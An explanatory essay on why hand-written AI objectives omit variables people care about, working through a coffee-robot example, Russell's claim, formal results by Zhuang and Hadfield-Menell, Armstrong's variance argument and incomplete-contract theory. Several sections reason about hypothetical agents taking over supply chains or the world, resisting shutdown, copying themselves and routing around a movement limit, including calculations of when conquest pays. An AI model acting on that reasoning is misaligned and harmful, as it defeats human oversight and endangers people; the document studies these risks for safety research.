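# Why an AI objective cannot name every variable the agent can influence

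## What does it mean for an objective to leave a variable out?

In artificial intelligence, an objective is a function that scores outcomes. Designers build or train an agent to find the actions that make the score as large as possible. The score depends on only some features of the world, and an agent that searches hard for a high score may wreck the others. King Midas's wish for a golden touch, for example, made no exception for his food, which turned to gold too.

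Some researchers make the stronger claim that nobody can write an objective that covers everything worth protecting for an agent that acts in the open world, because such an agent can change more things than anyone can list. If they are right, designers could not solve the problem by being more careful. The claim depends on several steps and on a few terms that are easiest to define with a small example.

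### A robot, a vase and two seconds

A household robot fetches coffee. Its designers have given it a single objective, which is to minimize the seconds between order and delivery. Two routes lead from the kitchen to the sofa. The direct route takes ten seconds but runs through a narrow gap where the robot cannot avoid knocking over a vase. The detour takes twelve seconds and leaves the vase intact.

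A variable is any feature of the world that can take different values and that the agent's actions can change, such as the delivery time, the state of the vase, or the temperature of the coffee. The robot's objective is −*t*, where *t* is the time in seconds. Suppose its owner would wait up to a minute longer to keep the vase. Her objective, in seconds, is then −*t* − 60*b*, where *b* is 1 if the vase breaks and 0 if it doesn't. The direct route takes 10 seconds and breaks the vase, so it scores −10 by the robot's objective and −70 by hers.

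The robot's function is a proxy objective, which is the objective the agent is given, as distinct from what people want. Under a test in the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a proxy is faulty if it doesn't preserve the true objective's ranking of outcomes. The coffee robot's proxy is faulty because it ranks the direct route first, while the owner ranks it last.

Such a proxy can look fine for a long time. On every day when the gap is clear, faster coffee makes the owner happier, so the proxy and the target rise together. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains why this is weak evidence. A positive correlation between proxy and target describes outcomes people have observed in some reference setting, but it does not establish that the policy with the highest expected proxy score also has the highest expected value on the target.

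An optimizer is a system that searches for the action or state with the highest value of its objective. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical definition. The optimizer starts with a probability for each state of the world and shifts those probabilities according to each state's score on the objective and a number for optimizing power. At zero power, the probabilities stay the same. As power increases, the expected score never falls, and the probability of a state scoring within any chosen distance of the maximum approaches one. For example, the Boltzmann optimizer multiplies each state's starting probability by *e* raised to (power × score), then rescales the results to sum to one.

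If the coffee robot starts with even odds between its two routes, it takes the direct route about 88% of the time at power 1 and about 99.8% at power 3. The calculation doesn't include the vase's value, so the robot is as likely to break a museum piece as a jam jar to save two seconds.

Researchers have built simulated versions of this room. In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (2019), a vase stands on the way to the robot's goal, and a robot that optimizes only the specified reward walks over it. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), an agent without an added safeguard breaks the vase even though it could reach its goal without any irreversible step. The designers put the vase in the way on purpose, so the experiments show that a missing term is enough to cause the damage, but they are little evidence of how often a real agent would meet such a case.

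The state of the vase is an omitted variable because people care about it but the objective does not depend on it. If the vase went from whole to broken and everything else, including delivery time, stayed fixed, the score would be the same. The score does not depend on the dust under the sofa either, but the dust is not an omitted variable because nobody cares about it.

A robot whose objective has no term for the vase may still leave it intact. Suppose steering carefully through the shards would add five seconds to the direct route, making it fifteen seconds. Going around the vase is now faster, so the robot does that. Coupling, a link through which changing one variable changes another, can protect an omitted variable as well as harm it.

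### Russell's statement

The best-known version of the worry comes from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook. *Of myths and moonshine* (Russell, 2014) was a reply on Edge.org to *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014), in which the technologist Jaron Lanier called fear of AI takeover a distraction. Russell considered a system that optimizes over *n* variables when its objective depends on only *k* of them. He wrote that such a system "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be highly undesirable. In the coffee case, *n* is two and *k* is one.

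People who repeat the sentence tend to drop some of its hedges. It uses "often", whereas a theorem would use "always". It also applies only to unconstrained variables, and a variable can be constrained without appearing in the objective. For example, a hard rule against touching anything on the floor would protect the vase even if the score had no term for vases.

The Alignment Forum post *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation* objects that the claim is still not immediately obvious. The post grants that the claim is likely true where maximizing drives the *k* variables themselves to values they would not naturally reach, but it might not hold if those variables only have to take some plausible value. If the coffee robot's task changes from "as fast as possible" to "within fifteen seconds", both routes get the maximum score, so the objective favours neither breaking the vase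 nor sparing it.

Russell's 2014 sentence is about what happens to the variables an objective leaves out. He developed the argument in *Human Compatible* (2019), and his later restatements emphasise the difficulty of specifying the objective. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, which summarises the book, argues that people can seldom specify objectives completely and correctly in the real world. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) calls the usual approach, in which people define a fixed objective and the machine does the rest, the "standard model" of AI. He allows that it works where people can state the relevant objectives in full within the machine's scope of action, as in puzzles and board games. His counterexample is medical treatment, where the relevant preferences belong to patients, families, doctors, insurers, hospitals and taxpayers, and nobody knows them all at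 the start.

### Absent, badly measured, wrongly weighted

"Completely and correctly" covers two kinds of failure. An objective is incomplete if it omits a variable, and incorrect if it measures the variable poorly or gives it the wrong weight. The coffee robot's designers might forget the vase. They might include it but detect breakage with a microphone, which would miss a vase that breaks silently on a rug. Or they might detect breakage perfectly but treat a broken vase as no worse than one second of delay.

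| Objective | Direct route (vase breaks) | Detour (vase survives) |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner wants: −*t* − 60*b* | −70 | −12 |
| Vase absent: −*t* | −10 | −12 |
| Breakage badly measured: −*t* − 60 × microphone reading | −10 | −12 |
| Breakage wrongly weighted: −*t* − *b* | −11 | −12 |

All three faulty robots break the vase and look the same to an observer, which is probably why people confuse the faults. Leaving a variable out of an objective is also mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero.

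The repairs are different, though. A designer who has set the wrong weight can adjust it, and in this room any weight above two will do, so even a bad guess may be good enough. A designer with a bad microphone can buy a camera. But if the objective leaves out the vase, the designer has nothing to adjust until someone thinks to include it.

Leaving a variable out of an objective is easily confused with measuring it badly. Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reported that when programmers try to list every goal and preference a robotic car should balance, the list inevitably ends up incomplete. Its example is a car that stalls in a San Francisco street to avoid something like a plastic bag blowing in the wind. The car's programmers had thought of collisions, but their rule treated every moving object as worth stopping for, which looks more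 like bad measurement than a missing variable.

The research literature doesn't always distinguish these faults either. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained agents on nine faulty proxies in four simulated environments and sorted the proxies into three classes. A misweighted proxy includes the right quantities but gives them the wrong relative weights. An "ontological" fault replaces one quantity with another meant to capture the same concept, such as using average vehicle speed in place of commuting time. A "scope" fault measures over too small an area, as when a city monitors only its highways and pushes congestion onto local streets. The last two are both kinds of bad measurement, so none of the three classes covers a variable that the objective leaves out.

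Yet one of the nine proxies has that fault. In an epidemic simulation, the agent tightened or loosened social distancing, and the true reward counted public health, the economy and political cost. The proxy omitted political cost, and Pan and colleagues classified it as ontological. The larger of two trained models imposed restrictions earlier than the smaller one. It kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low, but did worse on the true reward because it acted before the public could see a reason for the restrictions. The researchers wrote political cost into the true reward themselves, so the size of the loss means little outside the simulation. The result still fits the pattern Russell described, since the agent improved two variables while worsening the one its objective left out.

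Treating absence separately also limits the argument to one kind of flaw in an objective. Cross and colleagues distinguish proxies that miss some attribute of human value (their word for a variable) from proxies that depend on every attribute but still get the function wrong, and they find conditions under which the second kind is also catastrophic. Even if a designer could list every variable, the objective could still depend on those variables in the wrong way.

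### The argument in steps

With the terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. An agent that optimizes its objective pushes variables on which the objective does not depend to extreme values.
2. People care about some of those variables, enough that an extreme value does serious harm.
3. For an open-ended agent, one whose possible actions and effects nobody has confined to a set fixed in advance, no one can write a list that includes all the variables of this kind.
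4. So a fixed, hand-written objective is unsafe for an open-ended agent.

Premise 1 holds only under three conditions. The agent has to search hard, since a weak optimizer leaves most things roughly where they were. Some coupling has to make an extreme value of the omitted variable improve the objective, as the narrow gap does for the vase. And nothing outside the objective may hold the variable in place. Coupling can also improve the omitted variable. In one of the game environments that Pan and colleagues used, the proxy rewarded a plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible and did not depend on the game score. Larger models typically survived longer, passed more checkpoints and scored more points. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also denies that every proxy turns harmful or that stronger optimization always hurts the target.

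The argument still works with "often" or even "sometimes" in premise 1, provided that premise 3 is strong. If an objective omits a thousand variables and the agent drives 1% of them to a harmful extreme, that is still ten variables.

Premise 2 is obvious in its weak form, which says that people care about things their instructions leave out. The argument needs the stronger claim that the harm to those things outweighs whatever the agent gains on the variables in its objective. An owner who would give up only one second to keep the vase intact should prefer the direct route if it saves more time than that.

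Most of the dispute is about premise 3, which has to claim that any list people could write in advance will miss at least one variable that matters and that the agent is liable to change. The weaker claim that nobody can list every variable in the world is true but harmless, because most of those variables, like the dust, don't matter. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robotics paper, gives an example of working from a list. A robot arm carries a coffee cup over a table, and a prompt names eight available features, including the distance to a laptop, the distance to a person and the tilt of the cup. For each feature, the prompt asks whether a typical person would consider it necessary for the task, and the feature gets a zero if the answer is unclear. This method can remove features from the list but cannot add one that the list left out.

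In the conclusion, "unsafe" can only mean a real chance of serious harm, since the premises don't make harm certain. The conclusion also applies only to fixed, hand-written objectives, which excludes those that people revise after each broken vase and those that a machine infers from human behaviour. Russell favours inferring the objective, and wants machines that start out uncertain about what people prefer and learn it from what people do.

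The argument also depends on the agent having the means to do the damage. Lanier located the danger in the actuator, the part of a system that acts on the physical world. He argued that if small killer drones are loose in a city, it hardly matters whether teenagers or an algorithm directs them, so the actuator is what needs to be controlled. He offered this as a reason to stop worrying about AI goals, but it doesn't justify that conclusion, because people keep connecting capable systems to actuators. It does bear on premise 3, because designers have fewer variables to list when a system can touch fewer things. They may be able to complete the list for a robot bolted to a kitchen counter.

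## When does an optimizer push an omitted variable to an extreme?

An agent gains nothing directly from changing a variable that its objective omits, so it changes one only by accident or because the change helps with something the objective rewards. Whether the agent pushes the variable to an extreme depends on how the variable is linked to the rewarded ones and how much more the agent can gain from those.

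### Shared resources, by-products and indifference

Suppose the coffee robot also waters the plants. Its battery lasts 60 minutes, a cup of coffee takes four minutes, and its objective counts only cups. Watering uses battery time that the robot could spend making coffee, so it makes fifteen cups and the plants dry out. The incentive to cut watering doesn't weaken as the plants get drier, because each minute moved from watering to coffee adds the same amount of coffee.

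Some omitted variables change as by-products, without sharing a budget with the rewarded variable. When the robot drives faster, its motors get louder, but the noise rises only as far as the speed does. By-products can also be welcome, as when the robot clears toys off the floor to get a straight run to the sofa. The direction of a by-product's change can be determined only by looking at the particular case, whereas once a shared resource is fully used, more for the rewarded variable means less for something else.

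Some variables have no coupling at all. Suppose the robot can switch a hall lamp that makes no difference to the coffee. Two states that differ only in the lamp have the same score, so the Boltzmann optimizer from Cross and colleagues does not change their relative odds, however powerful it is. Being indifferent to the lamp is weaker than protecting it. Cross and colleagues also count a system that jumps straight to one top-scoring state as an optimizer. Their definition does not specify which state it picks when several tie, so the system might leave the lamp on all night for no reason.

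Exact independence is probably rare, though. If the lamp shares a circuit with the robot's charger and slows each delivery by a thousandth of a second, the scores differ by 0.001. That difference is negligible at power 1, but at power 10,000 it multiplies the odds against the lamp by *e*¹⁰, or about 22,000. A strong enough optimizer will therefore almost certainly push a variable that is only weakly coupled to the score.

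### Why the best plan lies at a corner

The plants got no water, rather than slightly less, because the problem is a linear program. The score is a weighted sum of the variables, and each limit applies to such a sum. On a graph with cups on one axis and minutes of watering on the other, the possible plans fill a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (15, 0) and (0, 60). Plans with equal scores lie on a straight line. As that line moves across the triangle towards higher scores, the last points it touches are the best plans. These are either a single corner or, if the line is parallel to a side, that whole side, including its two corners. So there is always a best plan at a corner.

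With *n* variables, a corner is a point where *n* of the limits hold exactly. If the limits are *m* shared budgets and a floor of zero on each variable, at most *m* of those *n* can be budgets, so at least *n* − *m* variables must be zero. An agent that divides three budgets among a hundred activities therefore has a best plan in which at least 97 activities get nothing.

A variable can still be pushed to an extreme when the objective names it. Suppose the owner adds the plants to the objective and gives each minute of watering a weight, measured in cups of coffee. A minute of coffee-making is worth a quarter of a cup. At a weight of 0.24 the robot never waters the plants, and at 0.26 it never makes coffee. Linear problems produce extremes whether or not the objective is complete. Omitting the plants is equivalent to giving watering a weight of zero, so the robot always makes coffee instead.

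Most real trade-offs are nonlinear. For example, the tenth cup of the morning is worth less than the first, so the best plan can lie between the corners. But *Edge instantiation* (Yudkowsky, 2016), a wiki article, extends the point beyond linear problems with the hypothesis that, for most objectives people might write down or teach, the maximum lies at an edge of the solution space that looks bizarre to them.

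In the article's main example, Bill Hibbard had suggested giving AIs the goal of making humans smile, which a system could learn from pictures of smiling people. Yudkowsky replied that the real result would be a universe full of molecule-sized smiley faces. Smaller faces each use less matter, so maximizing their number drives their size to the minimum. The battery example involves the same trade-off on a smaller scale. The "most" in the hypothesis is unproven, and some objectives, such as a thermostat's, clearly peak at an intermediate value.

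### A model in which everything competes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models the shared-resource case mathematically. It represents a state of the world as a list of *L* numbers, one for each variable that people care about, and calls these variables attributes. Human utility *U* is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so more of one attribute is better if the others stay the same.

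A possible state must satisfy two kinds of limit. Its cost, which is also continuous and strictly increasing in every variable, must be at most zero. This limit represents finite resources. Each variable also has a floor, below which it cannot fall.

The human can change the world only through a robot. They choose *J* of the *L* variables, with *J* smaller than *L*, and write a proxy objective that depends only on those *J*. The model requires only that the robot move the world continuously from its starting state through possible states and, in the long run, raise the proxy as high as it can go.

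Because the cost rises with every variable, lowering any one of them frees room to raise any other. This coupling is an assumption of the model rather than a result, so the model has no variable that the robot could ignore, such as whether a hall lamp is on.

Their Theorem 1 applies to every proxy that is continuous and strictly increasing in the variables it names. If the world settles into a final state under such a proxy, then every omitted variable is at its floor in that state. The proof is a short exchange:

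1. Suppose the world settles in a state where some omitted variable *k* is still above its floor.
2. Lower *k* by a small amount ε. The proxy doesn't depend on *k*, so the score stays the same, but the cost falls.
3. Use the room this frees to raise some named variable *j* by a small amount δ, keeping the cost at or below zero.
4. The new state is possible and scores higher. So the robot had not reached the highest score, which contradicts the assumption that it ends there.

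These steps don't involve *U*. The result is the same however much people care about *k* and however small δ is relative to ε. The robot will give up a large amount of an omitted variable for a tiny gain in a named one, as long as any gain is possible.

A human institution can behave the same way. Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, describes an academic department that maximizes its publication count. Because time is limited and the count doesn't depend on whether a paper is significant or original, the department publishes many variations on one paper. Neth also points out that the theorem covers only the end state of the process. It doesn't specify how quickly the process gets there, so an omitted variable might take a week or a century to reach its floor.

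### When the exchange does more harm than good

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the end state in Theorem 1 may be optimal even though a variable is at its minimum. The plants' owner, for example, might prefer fifteen cups and no plants. Showing that an extreme outcome is bad requires a further condition on what people want and what is possible.

The condition in Theorem 2 is that, for every utility level *u*, the states with utility at least *u* and cost at most zero form a compact set. A region of ordinary space is compact if it includes its boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity. So however low the standard of acceptability, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or unacceptable. The condition is stated without the floors, as if variables could fall without limit.

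If the condition holds, then for any proxy that omits a variable, full optimization can bring utility down to any given level or lower, however low that level is, if the omitted variable's floor is low enough. The proof adds one step to the exchange proof. Compactness guarantees that one of the acceptable states has the highest proxy score among them. Shifting a little from the omitted variable to a named one in that state raises the score above that of every acceptable state, so a robot that reaches this score has left the acceptable states. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse. When compactness fails, they can construct a proxy and a path along which the score rises as high as it can go while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

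Neth gives a simple case where the condition fails. Two variables *x* and *y* share a budget of 5, so *x* + *y* is at most 5. Utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y* alone. Moving a unit from *x* to *y* always loses one point of utility and gains two, so the trade raises utility however low *x* falls. People care about *x* and the objective omits it, but they would still choose the extreme.

What usually makes the trade turn bad is diminishing returns. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of a variable as the extra utility from a small increase divided by the extra cost. It measures how much good a unit of the shared resource does there. Their Proposition 1 gives three conditions that together guarantee compactness:

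- each variable's sensitivity never rises as the variable grows, and eventually shrinks towards zero;
- both utility and cost are sums of separate terms, one for each variable;
- each further unit of any variable costs at least some fixed minimum.

Under these conditions, each unit of resources moved from the omitted variable to a named one does less good than the one before and at least as much harm. Past some point, every further unit does more harm than good. For example, it might be worth letting a fern wilt to get a third cup of coffee, but not letting it die to get a fifteenth.

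### The recommender example

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of these four variables. Their squares can add up to at most 100, which represents the limits on the user's attention and on screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is very hard, so the proxy is revenue plus quality.

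The paper describes the starting point only as high in diversity and well-being. Suppose the four variables start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, and that none can fall below zero. The floor is necessary because lowering a variable below zero would increase its square, so the cost would no longer rise with every variable.

| Revenue, quality, diversity, well-being | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 7, 7 | 2 | 16 |
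| 5, 5, 5, 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7, 7, 1, 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07, 7.07, 0, 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

All four states use the whole budget of 100. At the start, giving up a little diversity frees enough of the budget to add seven times as much revenue, which benefits everyone. At (5, 5, 5, 5) the rate is one for one, and utility is at its maximum. At (7, 7, 1, 1) giving up a unit of diversity adds only about a seventh of a unit of revenue, and the rate gets worse from there, but the system keeps making the trade because the proxy still goes up.

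Nearly all of the proxy's gain comes before any net harm. Between the first row and the third, the proxy rises from 2 to 14 and utility ends where it began. Raising the proxy by the last 0.14, about one percent, lowers utility by almost 2 points. An operator who watches only the proxy would see it climb steadily and then level off, with no sign that utility fell in the last stretch.

A system that stopped anywhere before the third row would have left the designers better off than they were. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) gives a general result of this kind, called Goldilocks' Law. For any amount of information about people's real reward, however small, there is a proxy containing that much information with which a sufficiently limited agent beats the present level of performance. The law implies that a safe level of capability exists, but the proxy score alone isn't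 enough to find it.

Whether the designers gain or lose depends as much on the starting point as on the stopping point. If the recommender began at (1, 1, 3, 3), with most of the budget unused, diversity and well-being would still go to zero, but utility would rise from 8 to 14.14. Neth's criticism of the model builds on cases like this, in which the floor stops the loss early enough for the designers to gain overall.

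The harm from pushing an omitted variable to zero also depends on the human utility function. If utility is the simple sum of the four variables, it falls from 16 to 14.14, a loss of about 12%. If it is the sum of their logarithms, it goes to minus infinity as diversity approaches zero. The system would act the same way in both cases because its proxy is the same. Theorem 1 predicts where the omitted variables end up, but judging how harmful that is requires knowing the utility function.

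Curvature also makes the abrupt change in the battery example more gradual. Suppose the designers name diversity and well-being but give each of them half its proper weight. The system then settles at about (6.3, 6.3, 3.2, 3.2), where utility is 18.97, only about 5% below the maximum of 20.

That tolerance isn't guaranteed. In an example from Cross and colleagues, a restaurant's agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and buys ingredients from a fixed budget. One proxy that increases with both variables is still maximized by giving up satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. Their general result concerns plans on the frontier, where no variable can improve unless another gets worse. If people place a given low value on some frontier plan, then optimizing some proxy that names every variable will lead to an outcome with that low value. The result shows only that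 such proxies exist, and the outcome depends heavily on the shape of the frontier.

### Does a modest target remove the push?

When the coffee robot only had to arrive within fifteen seconds, its objective no longer favoured breaking the vase. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, raises this objection and answers it.

In Armstrong's example, an AI can make 10 widgets by conventional production, 15 by efficient production, or 30 by innovating. It can also make 10,000 by dominating the world's widget industry, or 10⁶⁰ by taking over the world and turning the universe to widget production. An AI that wants as many widgets as possible has an obvious reason to pick the last plan. One that wants exactly 15 seems to have no reason to, because efficient production already gives 15.

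That holds only if nothing ever goes wrong. Let *v* be the number of widgets and let the objective be −(*v* − 15)², which is highest at 15. Random events make *v* vary, so the agent maximizes an average, and the average splits in two:

E[−(*v* − 15)²] = −Var(*v*) − (E[*v*] − 15)²

Here E means the expected value and Var the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The identity follows from writing *v* − 15 as (*v* − E[*v*]) + (E[*v*] − 15) and squaring it. The cross term averages to zero because deviations from the mean cancel out. A well-run factory averages 15, which makes the (E[*v*] − 15)² term zero, but the variance term stays negative as long as any randomness remains. The agent therefore gains by making output unnaturally steady. Armstrong suggests that this could mean building excess capacity, taking control of supply chains and removing humans who might get in the way.

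*Edge instantiation* describes a similar case with an even simpler target. An agent must fill a cauldron, and it scores 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Flooding the workshop earns no extra score. But if making copies of itself that keep refilling the cauldron raises the chance of success from 99.9% to 99.99%, that plan has the higher expected score. The same applies to the coffee robot with fifteen seconds to spare. If a cat sometimes blocks the detour and makes the robot late, the route through the vase is more likely to get it there on time.

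So a modest target doesn't remove the push, but the identity gives a way to estimate whether the push leads to anything drastic. Suppose output has a standard deviation of 2, so the variance is 4 and the expected score is −4. A warehouse of spare widgets cuts the standard deviation to 0.5 and raises the expected score to −0.25. After that, nothing else the agent could do, including conquering the world, can raise the expected score by more than 0.25.

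Conquest can also fail. Suppose a failed attempt closes the factory, so that *v* is 0 and the score is −225. If success would make output perfectly steady, the attempt is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is below 0.25/225, or about one in 900. For an AI that wants as many widgets as possible, with 10⁶⁰ widgets at stake, a one-in-a-trillion chance of success is enough to justify the attempt. A modest target makes the agent far less willing to take big gambles, and I think this is a real improvement that Armstrong's conclusion understates.

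The estimate changes if the agent's main risk is other people. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone shuts the factory down. The agent then loses 2.25 points on average from that risk, nine times what it loses from the everyday fluctuations that remain with the warehouse, and no amount of spare stock helps. Conquest is now the better option if it fails less than about 1.1% of the time. A commenter on Armstrong's post makes the related point that almost any goal gives an agent a reason to worry about a rival with other goals taking over, and asks whether the agent could prevent this without taking over itself. With a target of 15, then, a weak agent buys a warehouse, and drastic action is attractive only to an agent that is nearly sure to succeed.

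Steps short of conquest also leave less for everyone else. The objective −(*v* − 15)² has no term for the resources used to keep output steady. An agent with money to spend could therefore build three backup factories to protect an output of 15 widgets, which would take land and steel away from other uses.

A designer might ask for less effort as well as less output, by accepting any plan with an expected score of at least 0.999 for the cauldron. *Edge instantiation* points out that flooding the workshop also passes this test. The agent is now indifferent between flooding the workshop and simply filling the cauldron, as it was about the hall lamp, so any other preference in the system can decide between them. For example, if the part that proposes plans favours whichever takes the least disk space, the agent may flood the workshop.

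### Does uncertainty make an agent careful?

A LessWrong post, *AGI is likely to be cautious*, raises another objection to Russell's statement. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can do most things people can.) According to the post, unconstrained variables are likely to go to extremes only if the agent knows its environment perfectly, and no real agent does. An AI that wants paperclips and could take over the whole solar system might still wait, because unknown physics could make its plan a poor one, or a distant adversary could notice the power output and destroy it. The post predicts that many intelligent agents will avoid extreme values they can't undo, and will concentrate on learning before they use up anything they may need later.

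The replies in the comments mostly accept that an agent would want to learn first, but dispute that this would help anyone. Gathering information uses the same resources as making paperclips. One commenter notes that a telescope better than any humans have built might take a sizable share of Earth's resources, and that the agent would want to make sure people couldn't switch it off in the meantime. The same commenter argues that an unbreakable hold on Earth isn't extreme by cosmic standards, and that a strong AI could establish one without killing anybody and then take its time over the irreversible decisions. Another reply predicts that cautious AIs would lose to a desperate one that doesn't wait.

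Another commenter objects that the post never engages with the claim from optimization theory. The post's author agrees, but replies that textbook optimization lets the searcher set the variables to any values, whatever values they had before. The real world has traps, which are states that no later action can undo, such as the Earth having been swallowed by a black hole. An agent that doesn't know which states are traps does better to model the world than to experiment, and to keep its options open while it does so. The author admits having no argument for the last step, from "irreversible" to "extreme", only a suspicion.

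This identifies a gap in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. Their robot moves step by step but always gets arbitrarily close to the highest proxy score eventually, so it has no traps to avoid. A robot that had to avoid traps would sometimes leave an omitted variable alone.

Caution, however, protects only the agent's own future score. The coffee robot saves two seconds by breaking the vase. If an intact vase has a one-in-a-thousand chance of someday helping with deliveries, the robot has a reason to spare it only if that help would be worth more than 2,000 seconds. Caution also does not prevent damage that the agent can reverse. The recommender could restore diversity at any time, but users would have a narrow feed until it did.

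The post predicts that the paperclips will come eventually. An AI could store humanity's DNA as a hedge, and wiping people out would then no longer count as irreversible. Uncertainty only delays the paperclips, because it shrinks as the agent learns. The length of the delay depends on how quickly the agent learns and how much it values the distant future, and the post estimates neither.

Another commenter would avoid the problem by never giving an AI a goal about the total number of paperclips. People would instead split the work into short tasks, such as finding the best layout for a factory's equipment, and the agent would forget everything after each one. Others doubt that most valuable work divides up so neatly, or that an agent would stay short-sighted if this made it less capable. Short tasks limit how far the damage can spread, but the optimizer still pushes omitted variables toward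 extremes within each task. If a layout program's objective counts only output per square metre, nothing in that objective rewards leaving room for a fire exit.

### When "often" is justified

Russell's "often" is best supported for variables that depend on general-purpose resources, such as money, energy, land, computing time and human attention. More of these resources would help with almost any ambitious objective, and most of what people care about needs some of them. If the agent has used up the slack and can still raise its score, the exchange argument applies, and the omitted variable declines however much people value it. There is no such general argument for by-products. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* says that the effects of optimizing a proxy depend on the measure, the feasible choices and the environment, and it is hard to be more specific about by-products.

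The agent also has to optimize the proxy far enough. In the recommender example, the net harm came in the last percent of the proxy's gain, so a mediocre optimizer could run for years without causing net harm, which would make the concern about omitted variables look weak. Each improvement in the optimizer brings that last percent closer if the objective is open-ended, but if it is capped, the danger arises only once the agent has a nearly safe way to remove its remaining risks. In both cases, uncertainty about the environment delays irreversible steps.

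For the extreme to be harmful as well, each extra unit of the variable has to matter less the more people already have, and the lowest level the variable can reach has to be low. This is plausible for most basic goods. People can lose some quiet, clean water or free time without much harm, but losing all of any one of these would harm them seriously.

Finally, a hard limit outside the objective can keep a variable from reaching an extreme, but only the variable it covers. In *Edge instantiation*, the designers of the cauldron agent forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material. The agent stays within that limit while building other agents, which then flood the workshop. The rule covered only what the agent itself moved, and nobody had thought to limit what the agents it built might move.

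## Why can the list of variables not be completed?

The designers of the cauldron agent could have fixed the 50-kilogram limit by adding a line about other agents it builds. After most such failures, someone can point to the missing line, which suggests that a more careful designer would have included it. Whether any designer could be careful enough depends on what "nobody can complete the list" means.

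The claim that the list cannot be completed could mean three things. Completion could be impossible, so that no amount of work before the agent starts would achieve it. It could be infeasible, meaning possible in principle but requiring more time or better techniques than anyone has. Or it could be feasible but not worth the effort. The argument against fixed objectives needs at least infeasibility, because if a full list only took a lot of effort, the designers of a dangerous agent could make that effort.

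Economists and lawyers have debated the same question about contracts for decades. A complete contingent contract is an enforceable agreement that sets a person's reward for every action in every state of the world. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that designers cannot write a complete objective for an AI system for largely the same reasons that lawyers cannot write a complete contract.

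### Variables nobody foresees

One of their examples is an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday at $200. It looks complete, but the parties wouldn't want it to require delivery after a hurricane destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

Either omission is easy to fix once somebody notices it. *Cognition and Incomplete Contracts* (Tirole, 2008) distinguishes what people could foresee from what they do foresee. Anyone can see that the price of oil may rise, but a buyer and a seller may still forget to link their contract price to it. The paper also separates the "search costs" of thinking through what a contract implies from the "ink costs" of writing it down. The people in its model know they have overlooked something, and they choose how hard to look for it. So for any single unforeseen variable, the argument often supports only the weakest claim, that looking harder wasn't worth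 the effort.

To certify that a list of variables is complete, its designers would have to consider every condition that could matter, and they would then face the same question about their list of conditions. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about software written by AI agents. It calls the difference between what people want and what the written requirements contain the "requirement gap", and the difference between the developers' model of the environment and the real environment the "model gap". Testing and experience can narrow both gaps, but in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either is closed. A list might still happen to be complete without its designers being able to know it.

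Maskin and Tirole (1999), in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts*, argue that the cost of foreseeing or describing events need not prevent an optimal contract, as long as the parties can forecast the probabilities of their possible payoffs. The coffee robot's owner, for instance, may know that some mishap could be as bad for her as a minute's delay without guessing that it will involve a vase. Two people can use such a forecast because they can still talk after the mishap. A robot with a fixed objective has to compute its score from what it senses, and it can't work out from a forecast of possible losses which route causes them.

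### Variables nobody can measure

A list of variables can be complete while the objective built from it is not, because the objective can only depend on what the system can measure. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take an example from the economics of incentives. A repair shop that pays its mechanics for each completed repair gives them a reason to tell customers that sound cars need work. The owner knows that honest diagnosis matters but can't measure it as easily as completed repairs.

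Adding the variable anyway can make matters worse. Shavell (2003), in *Economic Analysis of Contract Law*, considers a wedding photographer whose contract excuses him if he has a stomach ache. No court can check whether he has one, so he can claim to whenever he would rather stay at home.

Many of these variables can be measured with enough effort. Filming the photographer at work, for example, might let a court judge the quality of his service. For other variables, no known technique would give a learning system a usable signal. The objective can include more variables as measurement improves.

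Economists partially remedy this by weakening the incentive on whatever is easy to measure. A school can pay teachers a fixed salary, with no bonus for test scores, so that they don't neglect creative problem-solving. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a self-driving car might similarly need a weaker reward for speed if it is to learn cooperative driving from a less reliable reward. But the remedy depends on the agent having some other reason to do the unmeasured task, as a teacher may if she cares about her pupils. If the coffee robot's designers halve its reward for speed and add nothing else, every route's score halves and the ranking stays the same, so the robot still takes the direct route.

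### Variables whose value depends on context, and their combinations

Even if the designers list the vase and can detect whether it breaks, they still need to give it a weight. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe an agent that carries boxes across a room with a vase in the way. The agent might have a deadline that it can meet only by knocking the vase over. The boxes might hold medical equipment that trauma patients urgently need, in which case nobody cares about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. The right weight depends on the deadline, the contents of the boxes and the patients' beliefs.

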